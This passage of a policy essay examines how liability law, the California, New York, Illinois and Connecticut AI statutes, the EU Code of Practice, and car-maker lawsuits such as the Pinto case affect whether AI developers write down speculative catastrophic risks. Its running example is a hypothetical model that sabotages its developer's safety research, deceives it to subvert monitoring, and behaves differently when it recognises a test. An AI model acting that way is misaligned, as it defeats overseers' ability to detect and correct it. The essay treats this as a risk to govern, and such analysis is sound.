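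Because these definitions include foreseeability, a company that sends a regulator a summary of a catastrophic risk also comes close to conceding, before any negligence case begins, that the harm was foreseeable. SB 53's clause on confidential submissions reduces this problem slightly. It refers to assessments of the "potential for catastrophic risk", so a company can say that it assessed the possibility without conceding the risk. Cautious lawyers would still prefer to call the invented entry a research question.

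### Whether the entry has to exist

The quarterly duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 does not define an assessment or directly require the company to carry one out. A developer whose researchers only discuss the risk could argue that it has nothing to summarise. In California, it can also choose another reasonable reporting schedule instead of every three months, whereas in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

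The safety framework closes part of this gap. Large developers in California must publish and comply with a document explaining, among other things, how they approach managing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York and Illinois have the same clause, and New York requires the explanation to be "in detail". A company could hardly comply without ever considering sabotage of its safety research. But the law leaves the method largely to the company, and the duty to comply with the framework gives developers a reason to write a vague one, because a promise to keep a full register of speculative risks is much easier to break than a promise to "consider relevant risks as appropriate".

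A large developer in these states would probably have to write something about models escaping oversight, but not the invented entry. It could satisfy much of the law with a paragraph saying that it had reviewed the risk of sabotage and found no evidence of it. The three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. "We found no evidence" would usually be true, but it leaves out the entry's owner, unfinished action and open status, the parts that would help colleagues most.

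If the company reran the experiments and caught a model deceiving it, and this counted as a critical safety incident, it would have to report the incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. Such incidents include a model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The duty to report helps regulators, but it gives a nervous company another reason to postpone the experiments.

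The fines are small compared with what a company can save by leaving a risk out of its record. In the invented example, leaving out the entry saves the company $3.25 million, so a single $1 million fine would not change its decision even if the regulator were certain to catch the omission. If each missing quarterly summary counted as a separate violation, a year of omissions could cost up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. The regulator would then need a better than 81% chance of catching all four omissions in California, or better than 32.5% in New York, to make leaving out the entry unprofitable. Regulators are unlikely to reach those detection rates when only a few employees have discussed the danger.

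Illinois has the best chance of detecting omissions because its law requires independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the law's significant addition to earlier rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state had required such audits. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published, and must assess the company's internal controls. However, the audit is about compliance, so an auditor who finds no entry on sabotage can object if the company's framework required one, but has no general mandate to decide which risks the company should have imagined.

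Connecticut requires much less. According to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, the state does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that the state's definition of catastrophic risk also omits a model evading its developer's control. The invented entry would therefore count as a catastrophic risk only if someone linked the sabotage to a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime. The law does cover employees whose job is to address models that deceive their developers. These employees can use the reporting channel, but a report about deception alone may not concern a catastrophic risk as the state defines it.

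### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to requiring the entry. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and they can use the voluntary Code of Practice (2025) to show compliance. The Code's safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter also accepts likelihood estimates in words, so a signatory cannot skip a risk just because nobody can put a number on it.

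The AI Act defines systemic risk partly in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which raises the same argument as in California. But a company that has signed a code that names loss of control as a risk will struggle to say it could not foresee that risk. The code does not prescribe the wording or detail of the invented entry, so a signatory could analyse loss of control at length without mentioning that models write the software used in its own safety tests. Companies report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full.

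### Confidential summaries and employees' reports

The state laws hide these records from the public more than from plaintiffs. In California, New York and Illinois, summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from public-records requests, and the agencies that receive them must restrict access. (New York's exemption cites section 1421 of the act, although the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting slip, but a reporter might use it to challenge the exemption.) New York's office may pass a summary to other government bodies, and must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

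These exemptions apply only to the government's copies. They do not stop a plaintiff from requesting the company's own copy, or the full assessment behind the summary, in discovery. All three laws preserve existing rights and remedies, and none bars courts from using the documents as evidence. The New York and Illinois laws create no private right to sue over violations, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the record to support it.

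Redaction does not remove the evidence either. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not because they fear lawsuits, and they must keep the redacted information for five years. In Illinois, they must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

So these states already have a limited version of what Casper and colleagues propose. Plaintiffs can reach the documents, but rivals, researchers and the press see only what the company publishes. This weakens the pressure to improve, because a developer can't tell how its confidential assessments compare with anyone else's. Some of the secrecy has a good reason, since a detailed account of how a model might escape monitoring could help someone trying to make that happen.

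Employees may record things the company would have preferred to leave out. A commenter on the 2023 post looked for a law protecting people who break a company's rules on email and found none. SB 53 now forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority, and it bans policies that prevent such reports. A policy telling staff to raise speculative concerns by telephone might still be legal, because it restricts how people report without stopping them.

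The protection has limits that matter for speculative risks. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The head of safety research would qualify, but a programmer who noticed something strange might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". A risk with an unknown mechanism is hard to call specific, and nobody can show that it is substantial.

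The anonymous internal channel has a lower threshold. In California and Illinois, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates such a danger. The company must then send the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Connecticut has a similar channel with "reasonable" updates. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe the Connecticut duty as a quarterly report summarising employees' concerns, but the statute requires the company to share the reports themselves. A summary could soften or omit an engineer's guess. Pao and colleagues also warn that investors could compare these internal reports with what the company told the market.

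An employee could therefore bring the invented entry to the board even if the company's register had no place for it. But employees don't have to use the channel, and those who have absorbed years of advice about careful writing may choose not to.

### What directors risk without a record

Once a concern reaches the board, corporate law also gives the company a reason to keep a record. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for staying informed about whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no such effort, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. These suits are hard to win because shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

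*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a lack of records can count against a board. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained the company's records and alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The minutes contained little sign that directors had heard about problems known to management. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue because the missing discussions supported an inference that the board had made no effort to oversee the company's most important safety risk.

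In the *Boeing* case (2021), shareholders sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee specifically responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The court again refused to dismiss the main claim, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The settlement was more than 200 times the largest fine for a first violation of the state AI laws.

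Safety is as central to a frontier AI developer as it is to an aircraft maker, so a board with no record of discussing catastrophic risk would be running a serious legal risk. The state laws probably increase that risk. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, and they might once have treated a speculative danger that no law addressed as one of these. But a company that disregards its published safety framework is now breaking the law in California, which brings catastrophic risk much closer to what *Caremark* covers.

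Even so, evidence of a working system helps directors in these cases, and a system can work while excluding speculative risks. A board that receives quarterly figures on cyberattacks and bioweapons tests has plainly made an effort, even if nobody mentions sabotage of safety research. If the invented entry reaches the directors and they do nothing, shareholders may cite it as proof that the board ignored a warning. The safest record for directors contains the concern, the questions they asked and a date for returning to it. The money from a successful lawsuit of this kind also goes to the company, so it doesn't directly help people hurt in the catastrophe.

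Meson, a bank lawyer, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* that legal protection increasingly depends on a good record. Directors defend themselves with minutes, and Texas offers a defence to companies that can show they followed a recognised AI risk framework. But AI tools complicate this by producing records that nobody chose to create. An AI notetaker at one meeting can leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, a prompt history and several drafts, where a secretary would once have produced one set of approved minutes.

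These extra records can contradict the official account and may weaken claims of legal privilege. They also add to what the company must preserve once it expects a lawsuit. Meson recommends deciding in advance which document is the official record, then routinely deleting the rest where the law allows. One option is for a named person to review the AI summary, adopt a final version and let the raw material be deleted. The company must suspend deletion when a duty to preserve arises. Meson cites *Epic Games v. Google*, where unmonitored automatic deletion led to sanctions.

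This is sensible advice for most meetings, but following it could remove speculative risks from the record without anybody intending to hide them. A reviewer would probably cut an engineer's half-formed worry about sabotage from a summary. If the transcript then expires, the company loses the idea. If the transcript survives but the register omits the worry, a plaintiff can prove that staff foresaw the danger, and the company has no document showing that anyone followed it up.

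## The case for shielding risk analysis from use in court

A legal shield would let engineers write down a danger without giving a future plaintiff a document to show the jury. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, proposed a shield for car makers after a scandal over General Motors' ignition switches, which caused 13 documented deaths. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) points out that the 315-page report GM commissioned on the failure mentions no study of the safety of the switch or any other part. The report does describe the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but knew that nobody would do it.

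Viscusi blames the courts for much of companies' reluctance to analyze risks. In the 1970s and 1980s, the major American car makers calculated in writing what a safety feature would cost and how many lives it would save. Plaintiffs' lawyers showed some of these calculations to juries, which awarded very large punitive damages, and the companies learned not to make them. The calculations were also bad economics, because they valued a life at roughly what a court would award the family. But Viscusi doubts that correcting this would be enough to protect companies, since mock jurors in his experiments punished them even for sound analyses.

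The evidence for this history is weaker than the argument suggests, because a report that mentions no safety studies cannot show why nobody carried them out. Viscusi says GM's neglect was "likely" a response to earlier trials, but in a companion article, *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, he says only that it "may be attributable" to them.

### What Viscusi's rule would protect

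The proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that would protect a company if it followed the procedures federal agencies use to analyse regulations and valued lives as the US Department of Transportation does. In 2015 the department valued a life at $9.1 million, a figure drawn from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death.

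Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million and save four lives. The lives are worth $36.4 million on this scale, so the safeguard fails the test and the company can reasonably leave it out. If somebody is later hurt, Viscusi would let the company show the jury its analysis but would not let the plaintiff introduce it separately. He argues that leaving out such a safeguard isn't negligent (Learned Hand's formula gives the same answer), yet a plaintiff can present the analysis as proof that the company knowingly sold an unsafe product. The word "separately" presumably leaves the plaintiff free to attack the analysis once the company relies on it.

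If the safeguard would save six lives, it passes, because those lives are valued at $54.6 million. A company that declines it anyway gets no protection, and the plaintiff can show the jury the analysis. A statute would also have to specify which year's value of life applies. At the roughly $13 million that transport officials have used more recently, even the four-life safeguard would pass.

Viscusi also sketches a stronger version, in which companies could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for review and approval. A company that met the government's standards and adopted every design that passed the test would have a defence against claims of negligent design.

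### Why a company might prefer not to know

Viscusi starts from companies that analysed their risks and fared worse in court because of it. Other scholars have asked whether a company would investigate a danger at all.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models someone who does not know how dangerous an activity is but can find out before deciding how much care to take. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's result, which assumes that this person has no insurance and cares only about average costs. Under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, this person does as much research as society would want. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule.

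In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An accident would cost $1 billion if it is and $10 million if it isn't. The chance of an accident is 2% either way, and a $3 million precaution would halve it. If the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, an accident would cost $109 million on average. The precaution would save 1% of that, about $1.1 million, which is less than its price. If the company investigates, it can buy the precaution when the model turns out to be dangerous and skip it otherwise. For a dangerous model, the precaution would save $10 million on average.

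| Liability rule (invented figures, $ million) | Expected cost if the company does not investigate | Expected cost if it does, before paying for the research | Most it would pay for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.18 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| Negligence, judged by how dangerous the model really was | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | 0 | 0.30 | Nothing |

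Under strict liability, the company bears the whole loss, so it values the research at $700,000, as society does. If courts judge care by the model's true danger, the company would pay up to $1.7 million for the research, because it would learn exactly when it needs the precaution to escape liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe another 1992 paper, by Kaplow and Shavell, that found this kind of excess. But if courts ask only whether the company behaved reasonably given what it knew, an ignorant company pays nothing, and doing research can only oblige it to spend $3 million. In real negligence cases, courts also ask what the company *should* have known, which pushes companies towards doing the research, though this is hardest to determine for a danger nobody has studied.

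Insurance can further weaken the incentive to research risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that research is free, courts make no mistakes and potential injurers dislike risk. Even then, some potential injurers prefer not to learn how dangerous their activity is, because they can buy cover at an average price while they don't know, and research might reveal a danger that makes insurance expensive.

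These models don't show that a shield would help, since none includes a jury that punishes a company for its own risk analysis. In the example, the company avoids research because it might have to buy the precaution. Hiding the results from jurors would let it do the research and skip the precaution.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) models how liability can penalise a company for looking for crimes by its employees. In the model, the law automatically holds the company liable for these crimes, and the government can't deter the employees without evidence from the company. In an invented example, employees commit 10 offences a year, and the government detects a fifth of them and fines the company $10 million for each one detected. The company expects to pay $20 million. If it monitors its staff, offences might fall to eight, but if half of those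 are detected, it expects to pay $40 million. Monitoring reduces crime but increases the company's expected fines, so a company that wants to save money does less of it.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, looked for a rule that would fix this. They assume that companies maximise profits, and they focus on deliberate wrongdoing, though they say their general analysis applies to accidents with some changes. Their most widely applicable solution sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that does all three pays the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an offence does $10 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four, the company pays $40 million each time it is caught, so its penalties average $10 million per offence, equal to the harm.

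An AI developer that monitors its own models faces a similar problem because it will find incidents that outsiders would have missed. The comparison is imperfect because monitoring deters employees partly through fear of punishment, and a model cannot be fined.

Requiring victims to prove causation gives companies another reason not to investigate risks. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) considers chemicals that may cause cancer decades after exposure. The law requires victims to produce research linking the chemical to their illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but neither the market nor regulators put enough pressure on it to do so. Manufacturers can therefore generally avoid liability by not testing, whereas testing may produce the plaintiff's best evidence. Wagner reports that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce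 had no toxicity research.

Wagner limits the argument to slow, generic harms. The argument may not hold if an injury appears immediately or is so distinctive that its cause is obvious, so it probably wouldn't cover a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. It better fits the invented register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research, because a corrupted test could go unnoticed for years and only the developer would have the logs needed to connect it to a later disaster.

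The theory therefore supports Viscusi's account of the problem better than his solution. Wagner does criticize courts for giving manufacturers no reliable immunity after exemplary testing, but her main proposal is to make manufacturers responsible for basic tests. In a later paper, *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she argues that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately avoided finding out.

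### Secrecy, a bar at trial, a lower penalty or immunity

Legislators could protect a risk record in several ways, with very different effects on victims. One is *secrecy*, which keeps the record from the opposing side in a lawsuit, as attorney–client privilege does. Victims may never learn that a relevant entry existed, although their lawyers can still question employees about the underlying facts. Regulators usually can't demand a privileged document either.

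Viscusi proposes barring a company's risk analysis from use at trial. The plaintiff's lawyers could not read the analysis to the jury, but they could still read it in discovery and use it to find test results, emails and witnesses, unless the statute also excluded evidence found that way. Regulators could still use it to decide what to inspect.

Under a *reduced penalty*, victims keep the evidence and their full compensation, and lose only some of the punitive damages. A regulator can still see the record but imposes a smaller fine. *Immunity* from suit goes furthest, because the company pays victims nothing on the protected claim, however careless it was. Arlen and Kraakman note that some American states had given companies immunity for environmental violations that the companies themselves detected, disclosed and corrected. The regulator learns of more violations under such a law but cannot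 punish them.

The earlier cost model, in which the company faces a 1% chance of owing $1 billion, shows how each protection would change the company's decision to record a risk.

| Protection | What victims lose | What regulators lose | Net result of writing and acting (invented, $ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | −3.25 |
| Secrecy | The document | Usually the document | −1.00 |
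| Bar on use at trial | The chance to show it to a jury | Little | −1.00 at best |
| Punitive damages and fines halved | Half the punitive damages | Half the fine | −2.13 |
| Immunity | All compensation on the claim | The penalty | +8.00 |

Only immunity makes this company better off if it writes the entry, because immunity removes the $10 million the company would otherwise expect to pay. But a company that won't pay for an accident has no financial reason to prevent it, so it would write the entry and skip the experiments if the law allowed. The environmental laws tried to prevent this by requiring companies to correct the problem. A similar requirement would be hard to enforce here, because nobody can certify that a model will never sabotage research, whereas a repaired pipe can be inspected.

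### An entry with no likelihood

Viscusi's test multiplies the chance of an accident by the lives at stake, so it can't be applied directly to the invented entry, which gives the likelihood as "not estimable". Analysts sometimes deal with a missing probability by calculating how likely a harm would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $91 billion at $9.1 million per life. If rerunning the experiments costs $2 million and reduces the risk by a tenth, the precaution passes the test whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 4,550.

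Nobody at the company knows whether the chance is above or below that figure. If an engineer guesses 1 in 5,000, the company can decline the experiments and keep its protection, but it can't if the guess is 1 in 4,000. The rule would reward the lower guess, and no outsider could show that it was wrong. The value of a life is also less reliable here, because it is estimated from the extra pay workers accept for taking small individual risks. That extra pay is little guide to what people would pay to avoid 10,000 deaths at once, and no guide to the value of keeping human control over AI.

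Viscusi's rule also offers no protection while the entry is open, because it covers the analysis behind a decision to leave a safeguard out, and the company has not yet made that decision.

Wagner's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty suggests a more promising approach. Some uncertainty is preventable because it exists only when nobody has paid for the research. Other uncertainty comes from "trans-scientific" questions, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. In one of Wagner's examples, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would require exposing three million animals and comparing them with three million others.

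The invented entry contains both kinds. The company can find out whether faulty code has distorted its past experiments by rerunning them with code that people wrote independently. It is much harder to test whether a more capable future model would sabotage research. A developer can run a model three million times far more easily than a laboratory can feed six million mice, but finding no sabotage would prove little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A shield for speculative risks could require the company to resolve the preventable part and describe the rest honestly, without having to state a probability that nobody knows.

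### Whether a shield removes the pressure to act

A shield could eliminate the 6D effect, which works only if juries punish a company more harshly when it ignored a warning than when it tried to address it. In the earlier example, ignoring the warning doubled the extra damages to $1 billion, which was enough to make the company spend $2 million rerunning its experiments. If the law hides the warning from the jury whether or not the company acted, rerunning them saves only $1 million, less than the $2 million expense, so the company does nothing.

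But if the law keeps the warning out of court only when the company acted on it, acting saves the company $6 million. A conditional shield therefore puts more pressure on the company to act than no shield would. Viscusi's exception for safeguards that pass the test works similarly, because a company that declines such a safeguard loses its protection. For a speculative risk, the condition would have to be something other than a calculation, such as finishing the listed experiments by a deadline and reporting the results.

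Companies could game such a condition. Arlen argues that having a compliance programme should not shield a company from criminal liability. In a 2013 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she said that these programmes are "all too easy to fake" and that a company with guaranteed protection has little reason to detect and report wrongdoing. A judge can check whether an AI developer ran an experiment on time, but would struggle to tell whether its researchers had picked the experiment least likely to find anything.

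Viscusi's rule has a similar weakness even for cars. It fixes the value of a life, but the company still estimates what the safeguard would cost and how many lives it would save, and jurors hear about the analysis only if the company thinks it will help. Having the Department of Transportation review the analysis would reduce this problem, since the department regularly makes such estimates. But an agency reviewing a developer's analysis of research sabotage would have no accepted estimate to compare it with.

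In this example, even a well-designed conditional shield would not lead the company to record the risk, because the company would still be $1 million better off if nobody recorded it. Legislators who want the risk recorded would have to combine the shield with a duty to record it, and the duties in California, New York and Illinois are too loosely worded to guarantee an entry.

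## Do written risk analyses cost companies more in court? Evidence from car makers

The argument for a legal shield depends on the premise that juries punish companies for analysing dangers in writing. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits against American car makers. In the most famous, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a small, cheap car from the 1970s. The jury probably never saw Ford's calculation that letting customers burn to death would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel system, although the award is popularly attributed to it. The calculation was also about a different kind of accident.

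### What the Pinto jury saw

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The impact drove the Pinto's fuel tank forward onto metal parts that punctured it, and fire filled the car. Lilly Gray, the driver, died a few days later. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. He and Gray's family sued Ford.

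The famous calculation is the Grush-Saunby report, which Ford staff wrote in 1973 with a proposed federal safety rule in mind. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Viscusi writes that it valued each burn death at $200,000 and compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits. At $11 a vehicle, the $137.5 million would cover 12.5 million vehicles. Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto and a near-identical model involved only about 1.4 million, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on the ethics of the case. The report therefore covered far more vehicles than the Pinto, and Ford wrote it after Gray's death, so it can't have influenced the design of her car.

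The result depended heavily on the value Ford placed on a life. Ford estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths, which came to $36 million at $200,000 each. Preventing injuries and burnt-out vehicles made up the rest of the benefits. If Ford had valued a life at more than about $690,000, the benefits would have exceeded the cost. Viscusi traces the $200,000 to typical court awards, though the federal road safety agency had also published a figure of about that size in 1972.

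Accounts differ on whether the jury saw the report. Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs used it in court to portray Ford as callous, and cites a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The appeal court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), suggests that they did not. Ford complained on appeal that a lawyer for Grimshaw had told jurors there was "plenty of documentation" for its cost-benefit analyses, although the judge had excluded the Grush-Saunby report from evidence. Tamura did not dispute the exclusion, and answered that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features to save money. The appeal court reviewed the trial record, so its opinion is the better authority on what the jurors saw. Some of them may still have heard of the report, because the magazine *Mother Jones* had published an article about it in 1977, months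 before the verdict.

The documents the jury did see were still damaging. Exhibit 125 was a report by Ford engineers for an April 1971 meeting chaired by a vice president. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit Ford's cars with a protective "flak suit" or bladder for the fuel tank, to save $20.9 million. The part would have cost $4 to $8 a car. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour, and the executives who approved the car knew the results. Changes costing $15.30 would have made the tank safe in a collision like the one that killed Gray.

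Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of the crash tests, also told the jury that senior managers had known of the danger and gone ahead to save money. Although the Grush-Saunby report was excluded, the judge let Copp testify that Ford balanced lives and injuries against profits. Copp also said that Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out about safety. Ford attributed his departure to absences and poor work, but Tamura held that the circumstances of the departure were relevant to whether the company had acted with malice. Excluding the report therefore helped Ford little, because Copp was willing to testify.

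An AI developer should worry more about another exhibit, a 1971 study of what safer fuel tanks would cost on a completely different car that Ford planned to build four years later. Ford objected that the study was irrelevant, but the judge admitted it after Copp testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. After an accident involving one AI model, a plaintiff could make the same argument about a risk entry the developer wrote for another.

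Ford had less success with evidence in its own favour. The judge refused to let it show the jury accident statistics from Washington State, which suggested that the Pinto was no more likely than other cars to injure people by fire. The judge's reason was that the study would prove little and could prejudice or confuse the jury. The appeal court found that ruling reasonable because the sample contained few Pinto fires, the field reports may have been unreliable, and the figures included cars built after Ford had modified the design. *Polishing up the Pinto* reproduces figures from Schwartz that help to explain why both sides could believe they were right, since a car can have an ordinary safety record overall and still have a specific defect. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But in a separate comparison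 of deaths in rear-end fires, its rate was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into this difference, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its fuel tank at the front.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, has corrected a published account that attributed this cut to a negotiation. In explaining his decision, the judge said that exhibit 125 might offer a rational basis for the jury's original figure, but he did not say that the jurors had used it. A written analysis may therefore well have raised the award. If so, it was probably this exhibit, a budget proposal about postponing a repair, rather than the document that put a price on a human life, which became famous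 outside the courtroom.

In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of criminal charges over a different Pinto fire. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case that year, describes steady hostile publicity before the trial, which Ford got moved to a town about fifty miles away. The acquittal shows that jurors could hear a good deal about the Pinto without punishing the company. It doesn't contradict the earlier verdict, because the prosecution had to meet a higher standard of proof on a narrower question.

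### The Ivey memo and later verdicts

In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey estimated how much GM could reasonably spend to prevent deaths from burning fuel. He valued a death at $200,000, the same figure Ford used in its Pinto report. At that value, the deaths came to $2.40 per car on the road, or about $2.20 per new car, which implies one death for roughly every 91,000 new cars. Ivey added that a human life is beyond price, and that nobody could prevent every fire in a car that runs on flammable fuel. These caveats did little to help GM after plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the memo.

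In *Moseley*, a drunk driver hit a GM pickup truck from the side. The pickup's driver survived the collision but died when the fuel tank caught fire. A witness explained GM's analysis to the Georgia jury, which awarded $101 million in punitive damages in 1993. When a reporter interviewed the jurors, they repeatedly said of GM that "they knew". But the jury calculated the award by multiplying $20 by the number of GM trucks on the road and adding $1 million, without using Ivey's figures. Viscusi points out that the trucks' overall record was only slightly worse than Ford's, with 1.51 deaths per 10,000 crashes compared with 1.45. Georgia's Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in 1994.

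The memo came up again in *Anderson*, after another drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind and six people were severely burned. The plaintiffs said that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer position for $8.59 a car, almost four times what Ivey had thought it was worth spending per car to prevent the fires. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the trial judge cut the punitive award to around $1 billion within two months.

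One of the *Anderson* jurors complained that GM saw people as "just like numbers", while Viscusi objects that GM valued a life too low. At $7 million a life, the median estimate in the economic literature around the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car, easily enough to justify the safer tank. This comparison is a little unfair to Ivey, because the $7 million is in 2000 dollars and he wrote his memo in 1973, and prices almost quadrupled in between. But even after adjusting for inflation, preventing the fires would have been worth about $20 a car, so a sound analysis would still have supported moving the tank. Moving it would have protected passengers, and would have protected GM in court better than any rule about which documents a jury may see.

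Other cases followed a similar pattern. In *Stubblefield*, a fast-moving car hit a Ford Mustang II from behind and a back-seat passenger died in the fire. The plaintiffs used a proposal that had hurt Ford in the Pinto trial, which was to save $20.9 million by postponing fuel-tank protection. They also used a document that called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". Economists use the word to mean "additional", but in court it sounded as though Ford had refused to spend a trivial sum. A Georgia appeal court found the evidence sufficient for $8 million in punitive damages.

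Chrysler's case, *Jimenez*, was about a door latch. A six-year-old boy who was not wearing a seat belt died when his mother ran a red light, another car hit their minivan, and the rear door opened as the minivan rolled over. According to Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis*, a better latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, and the plaintiffs told the jury that Chrysler had analysed the defect and failed to fix it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages in 1997, but a federal appeal court threw out all of the punitive damages in 2001.

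| Case | Document the plaintiffs relied on | Jury's punitive award | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw* (Ford, 1978) | Proposal to postpone fuel-tank protection | $125 million | Trial judge cut it to $3.5 million |
| *Stubblefield* (Ford) | The same proposal, among others | $8 million | Appeal court upheld it in 1984 |
| *Moseley* (GM, 1993) | Ivey memo | $101 million | Appeal court reversed the verdict |
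| *Jimenez* (Chrysler, 1997) | Analysis of a stronger door latch | $250 million | Appeal court threw it out |
| *Anderson* (GM, 1999) | Ivey memo | $4.8 billion | Trial judge cut it to about $1 billion |

Only the smallest of the five awards survived intact. In another case, *Miles*, a Texas court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part, even though an expert had told the jury how Ford weighed repair costs against deaths. The part was consistent with designs that the federal road safety agency had found acceptable. Judges seem less troubled by such analyses than jurors are, but a company that eventually wins on appeal has still paid its lawyers for years and had its memo reported in the newspapers.

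Awards on this scale would also be harder to defend today. The original punitive awards in *Grimshaw* and *Anderson* were both about 44 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. This limit would protect an AI developer less after a catastrophe, because the compensation alone could be enormous and punitive damages might double the total while staying well below the limit.

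### Why the verdicts can't settle the question

These cases are well known because the awards were so large. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found only 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more in the United States, 95% of them made by juries. Finding a risk analysis behind several such awards doesn't show how often an analysis leads to one. The five cases in the table would be alarming if written risk analyses had come up in only ten trials, and much less so if they had come up in a thousand, but the table would look the same either way. It also leaves out any trial in which a careful analysis persuaded the jury, and any analysis that led a company to fix the defect before anybody was hurt.

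*Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a review of research on American juries, gives some reason to think the famous cases are unusual. It concludes that juries usually weigh conflicting evidence sensibly and try to reach verdicts they can defend, although their methods occasionally mislead them.

The verdicts also don't show what the companies would have paid if the documents had not existed. The Pinto jury would still have heard Copp's testimony and seen the crash test evidence and a burned child. In the cost model used earlier, *K* is the extra damages a jury awards because it saw the entry. Measuring *K* would require comparing similar accidents at companies with and without written analyses, and no two of these cases are similar enough.

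Withholding documents from plaintiffs can also hurt a company in court. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that a Mississippi judge threw out a verdict in Ford's favour over a fatal Explorer crash because Ford had waited until the trial began to hand over thousands of pages. The judge ordered a new trial and told Ford to pay more than $200,000 of the plaintiffs' expenses. Ford appealed.

### What mock jurors did

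In an experiment, researchers can change what the company wrote while keeping the accident the same, which real cases don't allow. Viscusi ran two such experiments on people eligible for jury service, with 489 in the first and 206 in the second. Each person read one version of a story about a car maker and answered alone.

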